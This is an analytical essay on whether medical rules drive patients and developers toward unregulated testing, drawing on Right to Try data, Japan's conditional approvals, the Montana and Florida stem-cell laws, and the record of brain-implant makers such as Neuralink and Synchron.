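Very few companies have used the Right to Try law. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) found no support for President Trump's statement that the law saved thousands of lives. The FDA doesn't publish the number of patients. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigned for the law, complains that the agency was slow to set up the reporting system and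 unwelcoming to the law in other ways. That may have hidden or discouraged some use, but it's unlikely to account for thousands of missing patients.

Dying patients already had another route, called expanded access, in which the FDA reviews each request. Between the 2019 and 2023 fiscal years, the agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests, or 99%. That rate overstates how often patients who seek a drug get it, because a doctor normally applies only after the company has agreed to provide the drug. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, says companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse.

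Large companies also have little reason to avoid a regulator whose approval they will need later. The FDA may know about side effects, seen in other trials, that a patient's doctor has never heard of. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had sought drugs through expanded access and only 14% through right to try. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who supported the right-to-try law, now thinks it has failed, although he credits it with making expanded access better known and easier to use.

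So FDA permission was seldom the main obstacle for these patients. The law's low uptake is weaker evidence about stem-cell clinics, because they were already selling their treatments without permission. Progress Educational Trust's *Unproven stem cell treatment industry in the USA* raises the possibility that right to try and an earlier access law helped the clinics spread.

### Japan's conditional approval

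Japan made a bigger change in 2014. It began letting companies sell regenerative treatments, which use cells or genes to repair the body, for up to seven years if small trials suggested the treatments were safe and likely to work. The companies had to collect further evidence from the patients they treated.

One of the first was HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells for failing hearts, which won conditional approval in 2015 after a trial of seven patients with no control group. In 2024 a government panel concluded that later data hadn't shown that the patch worked, and HeartSheet left the market. That year the maker of Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by poor circulation, withdrew its application for full approval.

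Patients had undergone these treatments for years, one of them involving heart surgery, and nobody could later prove that they helped, although this doesn't mean that they injured many people. Japan learned that the benefits were unproven because it had set a deadline and required the companies to keep records. An American stem-cell clinic can sell an injection for 20 years without anyone learning whether it works. Conditional approval is therefore a better way to test a treatment than an unregulated market, although a proper trial beforehand would have exposed fewer patients. It's not clear how many of the patients in Japan would otherwise have gone to an unregulated clinic.

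### Montana and Florida

In 2025 Montana created licences for "experimental treatment centers", which can offer treatments that have completed only Phase I trials. Most such treatments probably don't work. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reports that the licensing bill failed in the state's House before members revived it and passed it by one vote. Panama's government received a similar proposal for stem cells in 2022 and rejected it on the ethics committee's advice.

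Norton and Chan report in *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026) that the state didn't propose the 25 rules needed to run the system until April 2026. In a longer summary, their law firm, Duane Morris, explains that each centre would need a medical director licensed in Montana and an administrator, who could work remotely and run several centres. It's too early to know how patients will fare.

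Florida's law, which took effect in July 2025, is narrower. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), doctors may treat orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain with stem-cell therapies that the FDA hasn't approved. The cells must come from an accredited facility registered with the FDA. Patients must sign a consent form, and advertisements must state that the therapy is unapproved. WUSF's *Florida lawmakers approve bill to improve access* (2025) reports that both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

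Florida already had 333 stem-cell clinics in 2021, and such clinics mostly treat pain and orthopaedic problems, so the law largely authorised an existing business. The manufacturing rules could prevent some infections if officials enforce them. But The Niche's *New Florida stem cell law risks far more consumer harm* (2025), a post on a stem-cell researcher's blog, says the state can let any body with "expertise in stem cell therapy" do the accrediting, which might include groups linked to the clinics. Nobody has yet published a comparison of injuries before and after the law. Wyoming nonetheless became the fourth state to permit such treatments for pain in March 2026, after Nevada, Utah and Florida, according to *'Right to Try' Laws Place Stem Cells Front and Center* (2026), a trade news report.

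### Why there is no rate of diversion

To calculate how often rules push people into unregulated testing, a researcher would need to know how many people the rules blocked and what each of them did next. Kennedy is famous because he went to Belize for surgery. A scientist who lost the FDA's permission and retired, or fixed the problem and reapplied, wouldn't have appeared in a magazine. Kennedy could be one in ten researchers in his position who chose surgery abroad, or one in a thousand.

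The stem-cell figures are larger, but the number of patients treated is again unknown, and Turner counted only businesses. The 360 injuries would mean a rate of 0.36% if American clinics had treated 100,000 people in the years Pew covered, or 0.036% if they had treated a million. Unreported injuries would raise both rates by an unknown amount.

Even a complete list of patients wouldn't show what share went to a clinic because of the rules for clinical trials, since most of them probably never tried to join a trial. Someone who pays for an injection in a sore knee might otherwise have had physiotherapy or an operation. That person may have been misled and injured, but not because trial rules left them without another option. To measure the rules' effect, researchers would have to ask patients whether a trial had turned them away, and ask sellers whether they had ever planned one. Montana could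 collect some of this information by requiring its licensed centres to ask every patient and publish the answers with their injury records.

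## What does the record of brain implants show?

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, is unusually well documented for a maker of brain implants, mostly because its employees talked to reporters. Its history gives little support to the idea that animal-welfare rules push developers into risky human trials, since those rules barely slowed the company. The FDA slowed it more by refusing its first request to operate on people, and Neuralink responded with more animal tests.

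### Why developers need large animals

A brain implant can injure someone during the operation or fail long afterwards. In *Neural Implants*, Saver and Saver (2026), a law professor and a neurologist, list stroke, infection and bleeding inside the skull among the dangers of surgery. Later, the implant can damage the soft tissue around it or provoke an immune reaction that covers the electrodes in scar tissue. The brain also moves with every breath and heartbeat, so fine wires may shift. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), reports that many implants fail after their first year, often because the signal fades or the battery gives out.

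Engineers can study some of these problems without animals. Neuralink (2024) says it ages its implants about four times as fast as a body would by keeping them in hot artificial brain fluid with corrosive chemicals, and that it can test 400 devices at once. Its surgeons practise on gel brains moulded from a person's scans, with printed blood vessels and a holder that pulses about 1.5 times a second. But the company acknowledges that no model yet fully reproduces how living cells react to an implant over time.

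Neuralink tests its implants in animals, and each species has drawbacks. A pig's brain size and skull thickness are close to a person's, but its sinuses keep growing. A sheep's brain moves more naturally than a pig's, which makes sheep better for rehearsing surgery, but they tolerate long anaesthesia poorly. Monkeys can learn to play computer games through the implant, which makes them useful for testing whether it works. Neuralink says it doesn't commonly choose monkeys because their skulls differ from human skulls and they are hard to house.

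Neurotech Reports' *Neurotech's Ancestors* (2026) makes the industry's case for using primates, arguing that organoids can't model how a whole brain controls movement and that no alternative has produced an implant that restores touch. The first point is sound, but the second is an odd test, because an alternative method only has to reveal an implant's faults. Testing an implant in hot fluid can reveal a leaking casing as well as testing it in a sheep can, but it can't show whether a monkey will be able to use the implant to move a cursor.

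### Neuralink's animals

Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests* (2022) is based on dozens of company documents and interviews with more than 20 current and former employees. Reuters' sources estimated that the company had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. The figure is rough because Neuralink didn't keep precise records. Most of the other 1,200 or so were presumably rats and mice, which the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover.

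The total doesn't prove that the company broke the law or wasted animals. American rules don't limit how many animals a study can use, and researchers usually kill the animals at the end of a study, often to examine their tissue.

Reuters identified four Neuralink experiments, involving 86 pigs and two monkeys, in which human errors made the results less useful. Staff said they had to repeat the tests and kill more animals. In 2021 the company put implants of the wrong size into 25 of the 60 pigs in one study. A Neuralink scientist warned that the FDA's reviewers might see this as a "red flag", and the company repeated the experiment on 36 sheep. On two other occasions, staff attached the device to the wrong vertebra of a pig.

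Employees blamed haste. Musk told them several times to imagine that they had bombs strapped to their heads. Five people who had worked on the animal experiments said they had asked for a slower approach that tested one element at a time. That approach would probably have saved animals. If engineers change the electrodes and the casing together and a pig falls ill, they can't tell which change was responsible and need more pigs to find out.

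Most of these people spoke anonymously, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters. But internal messages support much of what they said. The messages also cast doubt on the company's claim that all its animal research is "confirmatory, not exploratory". In October 2022, Neuralink's head of animal care ordered staff to remove the word "exploration" from the titles of past studies, and some employees objected that this would be misleading.

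Neuralink had the animal ethics committee that the law requires, and by late 2022 it had passed every USDA inspection of its facilities. But a committee's approval of a sound plan doesn't prevent an overworked team from using an implant of the wrong size.

### The federal inquiries

In February 2022 the campaign group PCRM complained to the USDA about experiments on 23 monkeys between 2017 and 2020, when Neuralink was working with the University of California, Davis. PCRM alleged that surgeons had twice used the wrong glue and that two monkeys had suffered and died as a result. Neuralink acknowledged killing six monkeys on the advice of the university's vets, and called the glue problem a complication from an FDA-approved product.

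In July 2023 the USDA said it had found no breaches of animal-welfare rules at Neuralink beyond one incident in 2019, according to *Regulator says found no animal welfare breaches at Musk firm beyond 2019*. A Business Wire press release, *Elon Musk Company Neuralink Given Free Pass for Animal Welfare Act Violations*, complained that the department had let the 2019 violation go unpunished and had removed such violations from laboratories' public records.

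The department's inspector general had opened a separate investigation in 2022, at a federal prosecutor's request. One source said it concerned Neuralink's own laboratories. The investigation was still open in January 2025, when the White House dismissed her along with other inspectors general, according to Firstpost. No outcome has become public since, so the USDA's letter is less conclusive than it seems.

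### The FDA's refusal

Musk's earlier forecasts, collected in Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk's bid to test brain chips in humans*, cast doubt on his November 2022 statement that the implant was ready for people and that the timing depended on the FDA.

| Date | Musk's forecast | State of the application |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Permission for human trials by the end of 2020 | Not yet filed |
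| February 2021 | Possibly a first human trial that year | Not yet filed |
| April 2022 | A first human implant that year | Filed early in 2022 and refused that year |
| November 2022 | A first human implant within six months | Neuralink was answering the FDA's objections |

The company missed its first two targets before it had submitted any application. The FDA allowed the trial in 2023, and the first operation followed in January 2024. The FDA's earlier refusal therefore explains at most about two years of the delay.

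According to employees, the FDA listed dozens of problems, some of them minor. Its main worries were the lithium battery, the chance that the implant's tiny threads would move to other parts of the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. It also worried that the device could overheat. These risks are serious because a moving thread can rupture a blood vessel and a faulty component can send current into the brain. In the three years before the report, the agency had approved most applications for device trials, about two thirds at the first attempt and 85% after a second review.

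Neuralink tested the threads on dozens more pigs, and three employees said its leaders wanted to speed up animal experiments to answer the FDA. A rule meant to protect patients led to more animal testing, and the company's impatience made that testing worse. The FDA had also suggested that Neuralink might start with fewer patients and add more some months later, which disappointed the company because it could delay final approval.

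Neuralink did avoid one set of rules by declining help from the NIH, whose BRAIN programme offers implant makers money and access to experts on winning FDA approval. Musk had told managers that NIH money would bring unwanted public oversight and bureaucracy, according to one person who heard him and another who knew his views. A grant would have made Neuralink follow the federal policy on research animals, which covers rats and mice as well as larger animals. This supports part of the critics' argument, because a company gave up useful advice partly to avoid oversight. But Neuralink still needed the FDA's approval before it could operate on anyone, and the advice might have helped it avoid a refusal.

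### The threads that came loose

A diving accident had paralysed Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, from the shoulders down. In the weeks after his operation, some of the implant's 64 threads pulled out of his brain, leaving fewer electrodes to pick up signals. He feared he would have to give up the device. Neuralink restored the implant's performance, partly by making the software more sensitive, and reported no harm to his health.

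Neuralink had known for years that this could happen, according to five people interviewed for Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink has faced issues with its tiny wires for years* (2024). Three of them said the company knew from animal tests and had considered the risk too low to justify a redesign. One said the FDA had also seen the animal results. Neuralink went ahead despite this warning, whereas in the fialuridine and TGN1412 trials, animal tests had not revealed the danger.

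That may have been a reasonable decision. Engineers could have anchored the threads in the brain, but the threads might then have damaged tissue if they broke free or a surgeon had to remove them. Many patients would rather risk a weaker signal than a brain injury. But they can only make that choice if someone tells them about the animal results, and Reuters doesn't report what Arbaugh knew.

Some pigs had also developed granulomas, lumps of inflamed tissue that can form around a foreign object. One pig had a fever and was heaving after surgery, and researchers realised how ill it had been only when they examined its brain after its death. The company investigated for months and couldn't find the cause, but concluded that the implant wasn't to blame. Outsiders can't judge that conclusion without the data.

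So haste clearly hurt the animals, but the evidence that it hurt Arbaugh is weak. The brain moves, so wires can shift in a careful company's implant too. A slower company might have tried another design first, though nobody knows whether that design would have been safer. There is even less evidence that regulation caused the problem. If it had, we would expect to find an animal test that Neuralink skipped because getting permission was too slow or expensive. Reuters found no such test in three investigations, and instead described a company that ran too many animal tests too quickly.

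### Synchron's patients in Australia

Synchron, which also started in 2016, got the FDA's permission for a human trial in 2021, before Neuralink had applied. According to Reuters, studies of its implant recorded only about 80 sheep deaths.

Its implant, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube studded with electrodes. Doctors push it through the blood vessels until it rests in a vein beside the part of the brain that controls movement. They don't open the skull or pierce brain tissue, so the main danger is a blocked vein rather than torn brain tissue. But the electrodes sit farther from the nerve cells and pick up a coarser signal, which suits simple commands such as clicking.

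The company's first human study, published in *JAMA Neurology* in 2023, followed four patients with severe paralysis in Australia. In the year after the operation, none of them had a serious adverse event, no vein became blocked and no device moved. These are good results, but a study of four people can detect only very common harms. If the implant caused serious harm in a quarter of patients, there would still be about a 32% chance that none of the four would be seriously harmed.

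Testing the implant in Australia rather than the United States probably didn't change the risk much, because the same tube in the same vein can cause a clot in either country. The FDA might have asked for more animal data or stricter monitoring before the first operation, but it let the company test the implant in the United States soon afterwards, which suggests that it didn't consider the design reckless. This evidence is only partial, because by then the agency could consider the Australian experience.

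Synchron isn't a clear case of displacement either, because its founders developed the Stentrode at the University of Melbourne and began testing it in people nearby. Australia's lighter system for early trials may have helped, but the founders didn't move there to escape another country's rules.

Synchron satisfied the same regulator as Neuralink with far fewer animals, partly by choosing a less dangerous way to reach the brain. This weakens the claim that American rules made Neuralink's troubles inevitable. It doesn't prove that Synchron was more careful, because Synchron's implant is simpler to test.

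### Testing during someone else's operation

Some developers get their first human data from patients who need brain surgery anyway. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. While the skull is open, a researcher can add a new electrode, record from it and take it out.

Precision Neuroscience, an American company, has tested a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the brain in this way. In April 2025 the FDA cleared the film for use for up to 30 days. The following month, surgeons at the University of Michigan briefly placed an implant made by another company, Paradromics, in a patient who was having epilepsy surgery.

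This method protects participants. Surgeons don't open the skull just for the experiment, they can see bleeding at once, and they leave no device behind that could get infected or lose its manufacturer's support. If the electrode goes into tissue that the surgeon is about to remove, damage to that tissue hardly matters. The experiment still lengthens the operation, and a patient who depends on the surgeon may find it hard to refuse. An ethics committee can deal with the second problem by having someone other than the surgeon ask for consent.

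An operation lasting a few hours would show whether an electrode picks up a clear signal from a human brain, and perhaps whether it tears a vessel going in. It can't show what happens over the following months, so it would have missed the Neuralink threads that came loose in the weeks after surgery, or the scar tissue that can slowly block a signal. The method can therefore replace some monkey experiments on recording, but not a long study in sheep.

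### China's approval and the American commission

In July 2025 the Chinese government published a strategy that named brain-computer interfaces a "future industry", alongside quantum technology and 6G, and set targets for 2030. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted brain-computer interface for sale. NSCEB treats this as a sign that China can bring implants to patients faster than the United States by overcoming regulatory hurdles.

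An approval shows that a regulator was satisfied, but not how much evidence it had. NSCEB doesn't name the implant or say how many patients tried it, how long doctors followed them or how many were hurt. Those details matter because an implant that rests under the skull but outside the brain may need less evidence than one with threads in the brain tissue. China also has hurdles of its own. Since 2023, it has required a second, expert review of clinical research on invasive interfaces.

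The claim that China came first also depends on what counts as a brain-computer interface. Saver and Saver note that the FDA cleared deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes inside the brain treat Parkinson's disease, in 1997. NeuroPace's implant for epilepsy followed in 2013. The United States has no approved implant that lets people control a computer. That gap matters to paralysed people, but it isn't evidence that American regulators won't approve electrodes in the brain.

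NSCEB blames the lost lead on several American problems, including a shortage of research monkeys. The shortage is real and could delay tests of how well an implant works, which need an animal that can learn a task. But Neuralink and Synchron both relied heavily on other large animals for safety work. NSCEB attributes the shortage to disrupted imports and growing demand rather than to welfare rules, which fits the history of monkey prices. It also worries about the government's shift away from animal testing, although the new wording in the FDA's rules covers drugs, not devices.

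Budget cuts are another plausible reason for falling behind, but they aren't regulation. NSCEB reports that funding for the BRAIN programme has fallen by about half in three years. Reuters put the programme's budget at about $680 million in 2023, so it may now be around $340 million. That is a heavy loss for universities, where most of this technology began. It matters less to Neuralink, which turned down the programme's help and raised $650 million from investors in June 2025.

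NSCEB's case against the FDA is weaker. NSCEB says the FDA can take 12 to 18 months to review a new high-risk implant after its maker applies to sell it. But when the paper appeared in September 2026, no implanted brain-computer interface had started a US pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before such an application. The review can't have held up companies that hadn't reached it, though the prospect of it may have put off some investors.

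The paper also reports that new neurological treatments have only a 5.9% chance of approval from Phase I and take 11.1 years on average, but its source is a report on drug development. Drugs for the brain often fail because they don't work, so their approval rate is weak evidence of how fairly the FDA treats implants. Another obstacle is Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, which doesn't cover these implants, so a company could win approval and still struggle to find anyone to pay for them.

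The paper's recommendations are better than its diagnosis. It proposes that the FDA publish anonymous lists of common faults in applications, and explain each objection by stating what the company submitted, why that wasn't enough and what the agency needs. The FDA's refusal of Neuralink's application was confidential, so other companies could learn from it only through leaks. Published lists of common faults could save time without lowering any standard.

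It also proposes a single ethics board for each trial with several sites. This could help because, as Wilkins and colleagues describe, trials of brain implants are so rare that boards gain little experience of them and often have to relearn the subject each time. Few neurosurgeons can advise them, and the search for a cybersecurity expert can delay a trial. A board that reviewed many implants would waste less time and might notice more dangers.

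NSCEB's staff wrote the paper after meeting experts from industry, investment firms, universities and government. Its purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China, so it contains little about injuries. It gives no evidence that faster American trials would be as safe.

### Small trials and abandoned patients

Saver and Saver share some of the commission's concern about overregulation. They accept that the FDA's system has gaps but argue that most of these affect other devices too. Psychiatric drugs can also change someone's personality, and pacemakers are also hard to remove. If the FDA imposed stricter rules on brain implants alone, companies might put their money into other products. But in a Pew survey, 83% of Americans wanted regulators to hold brain chips to a higher standard than other medical devices.

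The gaps they describe are also a reason not to simply speed up approval. Trials normally end long before patients stop using the implant, so the long-term risks are still unknown when it is approved. The FDA can order companies to keep studying a device after it goes on sale, but for about two thirds of high-risk devices, companies hadn't completed and published those studies eight to ten years after approval. Patients can usually stop taking a drug, but removing an implant requires another operation, which may do more damage than putting it in.

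They recommend that the FDA require a short study in a few patients before any larger trial of a neural implant. They otherwise distrust special rules for neural implants, but this one would cost careful companies little because most already start small. Neuralink's experience supports the rule. Because the company began with one patient, it saw the implant's threads come loose in one brain before it operated on dozens of people.

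They also describe how the cost of regulation could harm participants. NeuroPace spent 16 years and more than $315 million getting its epilepsy implant approved. When it ran into financial trouble, insurers and hospitals refused to pay for trial participants' continuing care. The company eventually donated devices, and doctors treated uninsured participants for free. If a company goes bankrupt during a long approval process, its participants may be left with an implant that nobody can repair.

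Faster approval would reduce that danger, but it wouldn't help people whose implant failed its trial or whose company changed its plans. Saver and Saver would require companies to set money aside, buy insurance or post a bond before a trial starts. This would make trials more expensive and might stop a few small companies from running them. The requirement still seems justified, because otherwise the patients who took the original risk would be left with the cost.

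### The record by December 2026

By Saver and Saver's count for 2026, fewer than 200 people worldwide have received a permanent brain-computer interface for controlling movement or a computer. More than 30 of them have Neuralink's implant, up from nine in July 2025. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed the first American pivotal trial of such an implant, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. People with ALS may be able to join. The company didn't say how many patients it would recruit or how long the trial would last. The implant is still not approved for sale.

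The number of people seriously hurt is much harder to find. Neuralink has tended to announce its progress on social media, and Saver and Saver complain that this can hide safety problems. They want a public registry of every injury and recall involving a neural implant. Even with complete reporting, 30 patients are too few to rule out rarer harms. If a complication affects one patient in 20, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 30 would have it. Nobody can yet say whether patients are safer with an implant tested first in the United States, Australia or China.
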